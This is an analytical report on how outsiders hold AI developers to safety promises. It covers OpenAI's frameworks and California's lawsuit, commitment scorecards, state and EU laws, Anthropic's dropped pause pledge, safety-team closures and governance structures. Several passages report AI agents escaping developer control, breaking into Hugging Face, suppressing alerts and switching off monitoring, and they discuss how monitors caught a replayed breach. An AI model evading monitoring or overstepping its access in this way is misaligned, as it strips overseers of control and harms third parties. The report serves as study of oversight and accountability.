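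OpenAI explained what its rule meant in the safety report for the model the rule applied to. The Midas Project's best point is that if the wording was unclear, OpenAI could have fixed it before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not think the wording was ambiguous.

The group's argument about autonomy is weaker. It pointed out that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently, but a model can be the best available and still fall short of the level OpenAI had in mind. Neither side could prove its case because OpenAI had no agreed measure of that level.

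The attorney general's office, which enforces the law, would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. There seems to be no public ruling on the allegation.

The Midas Project had a claim only because OpenAI rated the model "High" as a precaution, without waiting for definitive evidence. GovAI describes a similar problem with Anthropic's old policy, which gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause.

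### California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Calvin and the Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, made a more serious claim. They told Fortune (2026) that the models involved appeared to have reached "Critical", the highest cybersecurity level in OpenAI's framework. At that level, the framework requires the company to have specific safeguards before it continues development. Calvin publicly asked OpenAI whether it disputed the claim.

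He had to ask because the company had not released the models. Critics could at least see that Gemini and GPT-5.3-Codex were on the market, but they learned about the unreleased models only because the agents attacked another company.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, could demand documents. He subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September and sued it on 16 November. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and with constant oversight, but missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack. It also alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later, and that the company broke its own internal policies.

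Even with a subpoena, Bonta did not get everything he wanted. The complaint describes OpenAI's response as publicly available information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI did admit to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If those figures are right, an outsider working from public information would have missed about two-thirds of the incidents.

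The complaint's title page cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, not SB 53. The competition law prohibits misleading business practices, so the state can rely on anything OpenAI told the public about safety, not just its formal framework. It also prohibits unlawful practices, so a breach of another law, such as SB 53, could still matter in the case.

California is asking the court to order changes in how OpenAI works, take any profits from the alleged violations, and fine the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, $2,500 each per violation. The fines would come to about $400,000 if the court counted only the 80 incidents, which would hardly matter to OpenAI, but they could be enormous if it counted every customer the company had misled. The court-ordered changes may matter more than the fines because they could include changes to testing.

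OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit seemed to single out the company for a problem every major AI laboratory had identified. He added that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has yet tested the allegations. Florida's attorney general has gone further than California's, asking for an injunction to stop OpenAI from working on its most advanced models without outside oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*.

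The attorney general's action is the closest outsiders have come to enforcing a developer's safety promises, but watchdog groups deserve little of the credit. They had questioned OpenAI's compliance months earlier, but the attorney general acted after an attack that made international news. By then, OpenAI had also paused some training.

Some of the evidence came from OpenAI's own publications. For instance, Bonta cites an October disclosure that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. Honest reporting therefore helped the state build its case, which may make lawyers at other companies wary of similar disclosures.

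### Scoring companies on their commitments

Individual complaints show only the cases someone noticed, so researchers have also checked companies' promises systematically. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored the 16 companies that had made voluntary commitments to the US government since 2023. They turned the eight commitments into a detailed scoring guide and looked for public evidence that each company had kept them.

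OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, while the average was a little over 50 per cent. The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the files someone would need to steal to copy a model. The average there was 17 per cent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

A company that scored zero might still protect its models well, because the researchers could count only what companies disclosed. The scores measure how much an outsider can verify, which is what matters for holding a company to a promise, but they could be a poor measure of its conduct. The method also favours companies that publish a lot. OpenAI scored high in 2025, and the incidents of 2026 still happened.

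In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray, Campos and colleagues (2025) graded twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where failures can kill people. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that adopted all the best practices already present across the twelve would have scored 52 per cent. Few companies stated how much risk they would accept, or what capability would make them stop development.

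A company could keep every promise in its safety framework and still do little. A compliance score is therefore hard to interpret alone, because a company that makes fewer commitments can more easily keep them all.

### What the laws add

When a framework is voluntary, an outsider who can prove a breach can only embarrass the company. A law can impose penalties for breaches, but it may also limit who can seek them.

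| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | From January 2026 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | From January 2027 |
| What large developers must publish | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | Summaries of the framework and model reports where necessary; the full versions go to the EU's AI Office | A safety framework |
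| Who enforces it | State attorney general | European Commission | State attorney general |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Can private parties sue under it? | No, except employees who suffer retaliation for reporting dangers | No | No |

Illinois lawmakers have taken up the same subject in SB 315, but California's law is the one that outsiders have already tried to use.

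The EU's penalties are the only ones in the table large enough to worry a big developer. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, a fine of 3 per cent would be €600 million. But the EU gives the public the least to read, because the full documents go to officials. A European campaign group may have to ask the AI Office to look into something the group can't see. The Code is also optional. A company that doesn't sign it still has to follow the AI Act, but can show that it does in another way.

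In California, outsiders can read a developer's framework, apart from any redactions. They can send evidence to the attorney general but can't make him act. A private person can sue under the Unfair Competition Law only after losing money or property, which rules out most campaigners. The state's AI law also protects a company from a charge of misleading the public if its statement was reasonable and made in good faith, which is easier to argue when the framework is ambiguous.

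SB 53 doesn't set a high standard for what goes into a framework. Johnston described its requirement as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. A company with an ambitious plan therefore takes on more legal risk than one with a modest plan.

Outsiders also need to check which document is legally binding. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and addresses its legal duties in separate documents, including a Frontier Compliance Framework. A campaigner who cites the better-known scaling policy to the attorney general may be relying on a promise that SB 53 doesn't cover.

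State laws could also be temporary. President Trump signed an executive order in 2025 aimed at blocking state AI safety laws, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. His administration's alternative, an accord that six technology executives signed in September 2026, is voluntary.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Even a clear promise helps outsiders only until the company removes it from its policy. In its first policy, quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic wrote that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its safety procedures fell behind. Anthropic dropped that pledge in version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026.

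Anthropic's main reason was that if it stopped while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It also said that governments had moved slowly, and that it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, so it couldn't use the crossing to persuade others to act. Anthropic added that it might be unable to provide on its own some of the protections it had planned for more capable models. For example, the research organisation RAND had concluded that the highest standard of security against theft was not yet possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

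Anthropic could have kept the pledge and defined the higher safety levels so loosely that it would always meet them, but it said this would have undermined the point of the policy. GovAI's writers accept much of this argument. They were initially negative about the new version but came to see it more favourably. They thought it was better for a company to be honest about its limits than to keep a promise it would not follow, and they had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause.

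Critics mostly objected that Anthropic had broken its commitments. According to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow the company closely believed this, and some concluded that no AI company's safety promises were worth anything.

The old pledge always had exceptions. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a catastrophe. The second widened this to cover any developer that was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anyone who read the footnotes would have known that the company might not pause. But this doesn't fully answer the critics, because Anthropic gave the impression that the pledge was binding and, as GovAI notes, did not correct it.

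Using competition as the reason is also questionable. GovAI argues that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation. The company could also have made more promises that don't depend on what its rivals do, such as a minimum number of staff working on its safety goals.

Anthropic still promises to delay if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of its competitors, or if it has strong evidence that all the leading competitors have good safety measures and it needs to catch up with them. Both promises apply only to models that could largely automate AI research or greatly speed it up. Anthropic judges the evidence in both cases, and an outsider would find it very hard to show that either promise had come into force.

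The change weakened outsiders' position even if Anthropic would never have paused. Before February 2026, outsiders could have accused the company of breaking a promise if it released a model without adequate safeguards. Now Anthropic can admit in a Risk Report that the danger is high and explain why it is going ahead. GovAI expects that to cause much less of an outcry than a broken pledge.

In return, outsiders get more information. Anthropic's Risk Reports cover some models that it uses only internally, and the company has to explain its decisions about them. A similar report from OpenAI might have given outsiders some warning before the Hugging Face attack, which came from models OpenAI had not released. However, Anthropic writes its reports itself. It must get an outside review only if a report covers a model above the research automation threshold and omits information readers need to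 judge the risk, or if its Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for a review.

### Changing a promise before it falls due

In July 2026 Anthropic made a small revision to the same threshold, clarifying that a model would not cross it if AI tools were greatly speeding up research but overall progress was steady or slowing for other reasons. Anthropic explained that it wanted to capture the start of a dramatic acceleration, which had proved hard to define. The revision also makes the company less likely to need an outside reviewer.

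In an earlier change, on 14 May 2025, Anthropic excluded theft by sophisticated insiders from the threats that its third level of security had to withstand, and it put that level into effect later that month. Anthropic reasoned that few employees were capable of such a theft and that insider theft wouldn't add much to the risks this level was meant to address. That may be correct, but a critic preparing a complaint about insiders would have lost the basis for it.

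Not every revision has favoured the company. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the Trust power to approve the company's choice of outside reviewers, and in July it required itself to disclose when it removes material from a public report. It also keeps a list of changes, so critics can see what it used to promise.

Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. Outsiders have no say in these changes. Anthropic must publish a new version by the day it takes effect, while SB 53 gives developers 30 days after a significant change to publish the new framework and their reasons for the change. Under either rule, a company can change a promise the day before it would have to keep it. If companies had to give three months' notice, outsiders could object while the old promise still applied.

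## What happens to outside pressure when a company dissolves its safety team?

A company that dissolves its safety team can expect bad press and sometimes a burst of outside pressure, but the pressure rarely brings the team back. The clearest concession after a closure came in May 2024, when OpenAI released most former employees from agreements not to criticise it. Leaked documents probably contributed more to that decision than the closure did. In the longer run, critics lose people inside the company who might have passed on their concerns, and there seems to be no study of how much this reduces their influence.

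The 2015 study can't show what happens when a firm drops a responsibility structure, because none of its 300 firms gave up a committee or report after adopting one. Even if adopting a structure raised a firm's receptivity score by 0.232 relative to similar firms, dropping it might not lower the score by the same amount, because habits may outlast the structure. McDonnell and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that firms tend to respond to activists in the same way over time, so lawyers who have settled with church investors for ten years may keep settling after the committee disbands. The reason for the closure also matters, because a new owner who is short of money might both close the committee and refuse activists' demands, which would make the closure look more harmful than it was.

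### Two predictions

Suppose a campaign group wants an AI company to delay a model until outsiders have tested it. If the company has a safety team, the group knows whom to write to, someone on the team may tell managers that the group has a point, and the team may publish research that the group can quote. The group loses these advantages if the company closes the team. Under the 2015 study's theory, the company should then become less receptive to the group's demands.

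A company that dissolves its safety team probably announced the team publicly and explained why it was needed. Closing it lets critics point to a broken promise that a reporter can explain in one sentence. Some of the staff will also leave, and they know what the company did.

Both predictions could be right at different times. Closing the team could help activists for a few weeks, while the broken promise is in the news, and then hurt them for years because they have lost their contact inside the company. A researcher's conclusion might therefore depend on whether they counted concessions in the first month or two years later.

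### Twitter, Microsoft and Meta

When a company dissolves its safety team, outside critics can lose people who turn their complaints into evidence that managers accept. Twitter's machine learning ethics team played this role after users complained in 2020 that the company's photo-cropping software favoured white faces over Black ones. The team tested the software and published results showing a modest bias, and in 2021 management decided to largely stop cropping photos automatically.

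Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and dismissed about half its staff on 4 November, including nearly all of the ethics team. He said the company was losing more than $4 million a day. Campaign groups urged advertisers to stop buying ads, and several large companies paused theirs. But the groups were mainly worried about hate speech, which other teams handled, so they would probably have done the same if the ethics team had survived. Musk did not restore the team, and in 2024 the company (by then called X) sued an advertisers' association over the boycott.

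Microsoft closed its ethics and society team in March 2023, during a round of 10,000 redundancies. The team helped designers apply the company's AI principles but couldn't block a product. The newsletter Platformer reported that the team had about 30 members in 2020 and about seven after a reorganisation in October 2022 moved most of the others elsewhere in the company. An executive told staff at the time that Microsoft's leaders wanted to get OpenAI's newest models to customers very quickly. Microsoft said it had put more people on responsible AI in its product teams and in its Office of Responsible AI, which stayed open.

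That November, Meta split up its Responsible AI team, which had existed since 2019. According to The Information, most members moved to generative AI products and the rest to AI infrastructure. Meta said they would keep supporting responsible AI work across the company. The team may not have had much power to lose. Business Insider had reported that it had little autonomy and needed lengthy negotiations before it could change anything.

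Both companies got critical coverage, but there seems to have been no sizeable campaign to bring back either team. Pressure on AI developers was growing in 2023 for other reasons. In March, for example, signatories to an open letter asked every AI laboratory to pause training its most powerful systems for six months, but they were concerned about the speed of development, not Microsoft's redundancies.

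### OpenAI in May 2024

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, led the team. Its job was research, not approving products. OpenAI promised this work 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years.

Sutskever and Leike announced their resignations in mid-May 2024. On 17 May Leike wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power. He also said safety had taken second place to "shiny products", a remark that Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli* cited two years later. OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other research groups, saying this would integrate their work more deeply into its research.

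Fortune reported a few days later, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had never delivered the 20 per cent and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power. The sources also said the company had never made clear how it would calculate the share. The pledge had a number and a time limit, but outsiders couldn't see how much computing power the team received. They learned that OpenAI had fallen short only because people who knew the figures told Fortune.

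When senators asked about safety that summer, Altman described the pledge as at least 20 per cent of computing power for safety efforts across the entire company. The original announcement had promised that computing power solely to aligning superintelligent AI. The broader version is much harder to check, because the company can decide what counts as safety work and no particular team would notice a shortfall.

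On the day Leike criticised OpenAI, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the company asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise it or reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI's governance team in April, refused to sign and expected to lose most of his family's wealth.

Altman responded a day later. He said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares, that the clause should never have been in its documents and that he hadn't known about it. On 22 May Vox reported on leaked company documents containing these powers, some signed by senior executives, including Altman. The next day, OpenAI told former employees it would not enforce the agreements and would remove the ban on criticism from its standard exit paperwork. It made an exception only where both sides had promised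 not to criticise each other.

### Did the closure or the documents cause the retreat?

The leaked documents better explain OpenAI's retreat. The company retreated in two steps, each about a day after a Vox article, and gave up exactly what the articles had exposed. It did not give critics such as Leike the safety team with enough computing power that they wanted.

Dropping the agreements was also easy, since it didn't delay any product, and keeping them could have hurt the company. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, the podcaster Rob Wiblin argues that AI companies respond to criticism partly because they fear their staff will decide they are "the bad guys" and become harder to keep. He wants more such criticism, but his argument fits this episode well. Every OpenAI employee with shares had a personal reason to care about the clause, even those with no interest in superintelligence.

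The closure still helped, probably by giving the documents a much larger audience, and it may have encouraged people to leak them. Two well-known safety researchers had just left, and people wanted to know why departing staff said so little. When Kokotajlo had mentioned online earlier that he had given up his shares, the reaction was much smaller. OpenAI's later closures involved no comparable leak and led to no comparable retreat, but one case with a leak and a few without are weak evidence.

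OpenAI's board set up a Safety and Security Committee on 28 May, eleven days after Leike's criticism. Pressure seems to have produced a new responsibility structure, which fits the first half of the 2015 argument. But OpenAI had just begun training its next major model, so it might have formed the committee anyway.

### A right to warn

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published the open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". According to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), they argued that AI companies "have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". They asked companies to do four things:

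- drop agreements that ban criticism about risks;
- let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and independent experts;
- support a culture of open criticism;
- not retaliate against staff who go public after other routes have failed.

OpenAI had already conceded much of the first demand. The last demand was the hardest for any company to accept, because it could protect someone who published confidential information. The Star's *Former OpenAI employees lead push to protect whistleblowers flagging artificial intelligence risks* (2024) describes the letter as a request to protect researchers who raise concerns internally or publicly.

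Several of the former OpenAI employees who signed, including Kokotajlo, had left before the Superalignment team closed, so the closure mainly gave them a good time to speak out rather than turning them into critics.

Politicians soon used what former staff had revealed. In July, five senators asked OpenAI about its safety commitments and employee agreements after anonymous whistleblowers filed a complaint with the SEC (Whistleblowers Blog, *Following whistleblower disclosure senators demand answers from OpenAI*). Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan sent their own letter, which cited a 2022 test in India of a new version of Microsoft's Bing that used GPT-4 before OpenAI's safety board had approved it. Microsoft denied this at first but changed its account after a former OpenAI employee spoke out. A campaign group without a source inside the company would have had almost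 no chance of discovering the test.

Departing staff don't always become critics whom activists can use, though. Leike joined Anthropic within two weeks of leaving, and Sutskever started an AI company. Both could keep working on safety, but people with new jobs in the same industry may have other reasons to be careful about what they say in public.

### OpenAI's later reorganisations

In October 2024 Miles Brundage announced he was leaving OpenAI and that the company was disbanding his AGI Readiness team. The team advised OpenAI on how well it and the rest of the world were prepared for AI that can do most human work, but it had no power over releases. Its members moved to other teams. Brundage wanted more freedom to publish and later founded an institute that promotes outside audits of AI companies, so in this case the closure did free a knowledgeable critic to work from outside the company.

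OpenAI had created a Mission Alignment team that September to promote its stated aim of making advanced AI benefit everyone. It disbanded the team early in 2026, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Its seven employees moved elsewhere in the company. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became OpenAI's "chief futurist" and had left by August.

More changes followed in July. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety, was leaving and that OpenAI was merging safety with research under a new vice-president. Chen (2026) noted in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* that one executive would now be in charge of both. She can move researchers to safety work more easily, but she also has to choose between safety and research when they compete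 for people or time.

The closure of OpenAI's Preparedness team, the most serious case, is in dispute. The team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI shut it at the end of July. Senior staff in existing teams took over biological and cyber risks. The team's head, Dylan Scandinaro, stayed to work on AI that can improve itself. The company described the change as part of a "streamlining" process (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*).

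OpenAI told reporters, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." It said its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) changed its headline after the denial. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, points out that the Financial Times had described much the same division of duties and has not withdrawn its report. The disagreement is largely over whether specialists who work in different teams but report to one boss still count as a team. Outsiders can't settle that from a press statement, so it is hard for them even to accuse the company of closing a team.

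It is also hard to tell how outsiders responded to the reorganisation. Lawmakers, watchdogs and California's attorney general all put pressure on OpenAI that autumn, but the Hugging Face attack was reason enough for them to do so.

Having the team hadn't prevented the attack either. According to a letter from House Democrats citing The New York Times, two employees warned executives months beforehand that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives answered that testing had to be quick to keep releases on schedule. OpenAI still had its Preparedness team at that point, so critics who blame the closure for a loss of influence may be overestimating how much influence there was.

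Meta gave up on a new safety team even faster. In June 2026 it hired the founders and staff of Virtue AI, a start-up that tested AI systems for weaknesses. People Matters' *Meta hired an AI safety team* reports that they were gone about four months later. A Meta spokesperson said the arrangement "didn't work out as planned" and that the company remained committed to safety work.

### Three dismissals and a lost channel

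By 1 October 2026, OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The firings are the best recent evidence of how critics can lose their contacts inside a company, although they did not close a team. The three had argued against designing AI models in ways that make the models' reasoning harder for people to read. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times, reports that the company investigated a leak about such designs and examined the researchers' phones. The company found that some of the researchers had used disappearing messages with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the non-profit Redwood Research.

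OpenAI said it dismissed the researchers for mishandling sensitive information, not for raising concerns. The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. Balesni says he had permission to discuss a proposal with Greenblatt, and Greenblatt denies giving secrets to reporters. Without the company's evidence, outsiders can't tell who is right.

The dismissals could discourage contact with outsiders even if OpenAI had good grounds for them. Korbak said former colleagues told him they were now afraid to talk to third parties. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that the three asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside assessors and to protect open discussion between its researchers and other safety experts.

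Outside pressure rose at once. Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* (2026) reported that one campaigner contrasted the firings with Altman's call to slow AI development. Twenty House Democrats asked Altman on 29 October to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that they also wanted OpenAI to keep its most capable models on hold until there was independent oversight.

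OpenAI stood by the dismissals, but said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and agreed that the industry should keep models' reasoning open to monitoring. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces its reply. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Altman had promised embedded assessors on 12 September, before the firings, so the agreements may not have been a concession to the fired researchers. OpenAI linked them to the White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

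The assessors may replace some of the contact that outsiders have lost. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. But it can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Mowshowitz, who sets out these terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the scheme but says it falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

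### Companies that cut diversity and sustainability posts

Other industries should offer better evidence, because many large US companies have recently cut diversity or sustainability work, some because activists asked them to. In June 2024 the farm supplies chain Tractor Supply said it would eliminate its diversity roles and withdraw its carbon targets after a conservative campaign against them. The company became less open to one set of activists by conceding to another. To capture this, a study would have to record what each group wanted, as well as counting closures or scoring receptivity.

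The retailer Target ended its diversity goals in January 2025, and Black church leaders and other campaigners, who had come to expect more from the company, organised boycotts. Comparable sales fell by 3.8 per cent in the quarter to early May. Target named the reaction to its decision as one cause, along with weak consumer confidence and uncertainty over tariffs, so the boycott's share of the fall is unknown.

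Investors mostly did not support attacks on diversity programmes. That same January, Costco shareholders cast more than 98 per cent of their votes against a proposal asking the company to report on the risks of its diversity work. The vote doesn't show how investors treat companies that have already made cuts.

There appears to be no study of whether companies that cut these posts in 2025 and 2026 later settled fewer proposals. Chu and colleagues' worldwide data would be a good place to start, since it includes many companies that dissolved committees, about one committee in six. A researcher could compare how those companies responded to activists before and after the committee was dissolved, leaving out cases where a new owner or chief executive arrived at the same time.

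### Can spreading safety work make it stronger?

Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI have defended closures by saying that safety work would continue elsewhere in the company. This can be a good argument. A central team of thirty can't examine every product and may see one only shortly before launch, when changes are expensive. An engineer who works with the designers every day can catch a fault early. The AI ethics staff whom Ali and colleagues interviewed had trouble getting product teams' attention, and people inside those teams might find it easier.

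But an engineer in a product team usually answers to a manager who wants the product to launch. Someone also has to consider dangers that cross team boundaries, such as a model that can find security flaws and work unsupervised for days. David Robinson, who led OpenAI's work on safety transparency until he resigned, argued in The Atlantic that AI companies have far less redundancy than industries such as nuclear power. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* summarises his essay. On that view, a central team is worth having even if it repeats some of the product teams' checks. The companies' argument is a reason to put more safety staff into product teams, but not a reason to close the central team.

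A company could show that spreading safety work across the company had helped by publishing figures from before and after the change. The most useful information would be how many people and how much computing power it devotes to safety, how long testers get with each model, who can delay a release and how often they have done so. The time it takes to fix a reported fault would be especially useful to outsiders. If the typical fix took 40 days under the central team and 15 days afterwards, critics would have little reason to complain.

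OpenAI offered one piece of evidence of this kind in October, when it said that its new monitoring systems flagged the problem more than 30 hours ahead in a replay of the Hugging Face breach. That would have been enough time to stop the agents. However, OpenAI already knew what the attack looked like, and a monitor can catch almost anything if it raises enough false alarms. A fairer test would use incidents the monitor's designers hadn't seen and count the false alarms. METR's assessment, which covers monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, could provide such a test.

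## Do AI developers with safety structures yield more to outside pressure?

AI developers have given way to outsiders several times since 2024, but there is no good evidence that those with stronger safety structures do so more often. Most concessions went to people with legal or commercial power over the company, such as regulators and users. OpenAI's restructuring best supports the view that structures help, because a charity controlled the company and two state attorneys general had authority over the charity. But xAI, which has much less formal oversight, changed its product soon after a public outcry.

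### Who can overrule the management?

The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, controls OpenAI Group, the company that makes ChatGPT. It alone can appoint the company's directors, and it can remove them. On safety and security, the directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, and not shareholders' gains or losses. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. OpenAI accepted these terms in 2025, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

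The committee OpenAI set up in 2024 could at first only make recommendations, and its members included Sam Altman, the chief executive. He left that September, when the committee gained the power to delay a release, as Engadget's *OpenAI's new safety board has more power and no Sam Altman* reports. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, can attend OpenAI's board meetings but is not a director.

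Most of the foundation's other directors sit on both boards, with only two exceptions out of 11 according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign page. Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen called the non-profit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). The non-profit's board did try once, in November 2023, when it dismissed Altman, but he was back within five days after investors objected and most of the staff threatened to leave. Investors and staff can therefore defeat a board even when it has all the legal power it needs.

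Anthropic's equivalent is the Long-Term Benefit Trust. It holds a special class of shares that have no economic value but let it elect a growing number of the board's seven members, and eventually a majority, according to UA.News' *Astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs joins Anthropic trust*. The trustees, who include the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, own no stake in the company. They can remove the directors they appoint, NDTV Profit's *Former Fed Chairman Ben Bernanke Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust* reports. When a trustee leaves, the others choose a replacement in consultation with Anthropic (CIOL's *Anthropic Appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to AI Oversight Trust*).

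The two arrangements differ most in who can enforce them. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents the people a charity is supposed to benefit, which in OpenAI's case means everyone. No charity controls Anthropic. It is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh the public interest alongside shareholders' interests, and in Delaware only shareholders can sue over how the directors do this. To sue, they must own at least 2 per cent of the shares or, at a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Anthropic's stock market debut in November 2026 therefore greatly reduced the stake needed for such a lawsuit, although a campaign group would still need a rich supporter.

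Google, Meta and xAI have no comparable body. Founders control more than half the votes at Meta and at Google's parent, Alphabet, so a board committee at either company can't defy them for long. Meta's Oversight Board makes binding rulings on individual Facebook and Instagram posts, but it has no authority over AI models. xAI gave up its status as a public benefit corporation in 2024.

### OpenAI's restructuring

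Investors put $6.6 billion into OpenAI in late 2024. The money would turn into debt unless the company became a more conventional business, according to The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission*. In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to let the company run itself and leave the non-profit with charitable work in areas such as health care and education.

Critics took their case to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states. A coalition called Not For Private Gain, which included former OpenAI staff and the advocacy group Encode, sent them an open letter in April 2025. On 5 May OpenAI announced that the non-profit would keep control after all. Negotiations over the details lasted until October, when both states agreed not to object.

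In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain counted 20 concessions to the attorneys general and called the outcome a substantial improvement on the original proposal. The company must publish a report on its mission at least once a year, and most of its directors must be independent. The non-profit got a 26 per cent stake worth about $130 billion, whereas reports in January had suggested $30 billion. The company also adopted OpenAI's charter, which includes a promise to stop competing with and start helping a safety-conscious rival that is close to building AGI.

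The coalition also lost on many points. Before the restructuring, the non-profit managed the whole business, had the right to govern AGI and was entitled to all profits above a cap. It now has a veto over safety decisions but not over matters such as lobbying. Shareholders can dismiss directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any year. The non-profit will receive extra shares if the company's value rises tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that this could bias the safety committee towards releasing models quickly.

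The most important concession was the committee's power to halt a release, which it already had. The agreement with California describes this power as "consistent with current practice". The critics and the attorneys general stopped OpenAI from weakening an existing structure. That is valuable, but it isn't the same as making the company safer than it was in 2024.

It is also hard to say how much the critics contributed. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened her review on 9 October 2024, six months before the open letter. Her office says OpenAI changed its plan after "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, says in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (California Department of Justice, 2025) that his office investigated for a year and a half. Both states had leverage because, under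 the investors' terms, a long court case could have cost OpenAI billions.

OpenAI may have had its own reason to strengthen the non-profit. In February 2025, Elon Musk led a bid to buy control of OpenAI. That month, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was considering giving the non-profit special voting rights to fend off a hostile takeover (cited in Not For Private Gain).

The episode doesn't quite fit the theory of private politics, because these activists went through the state. They could do so because OpenAI was a charity. If it had started as an ordinary business, the same letter would have had no legal force behind it. So the structure probably helped outsiders by giving public officials authority over the company, but there is no sign that it made OpenAI's managers more sympathetic.

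### A year under the agreement

The agreement with California, which neither side can end alone, created a new channel for outside pressure. Under the memorandum (California Department of Justice, 2025), senior managers must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of a foundation committee twice a year. OpenAI must give 21 days' notice before a change of control or a change to the company's mission, and the state can hire experts at the foundation's expense to review the change.

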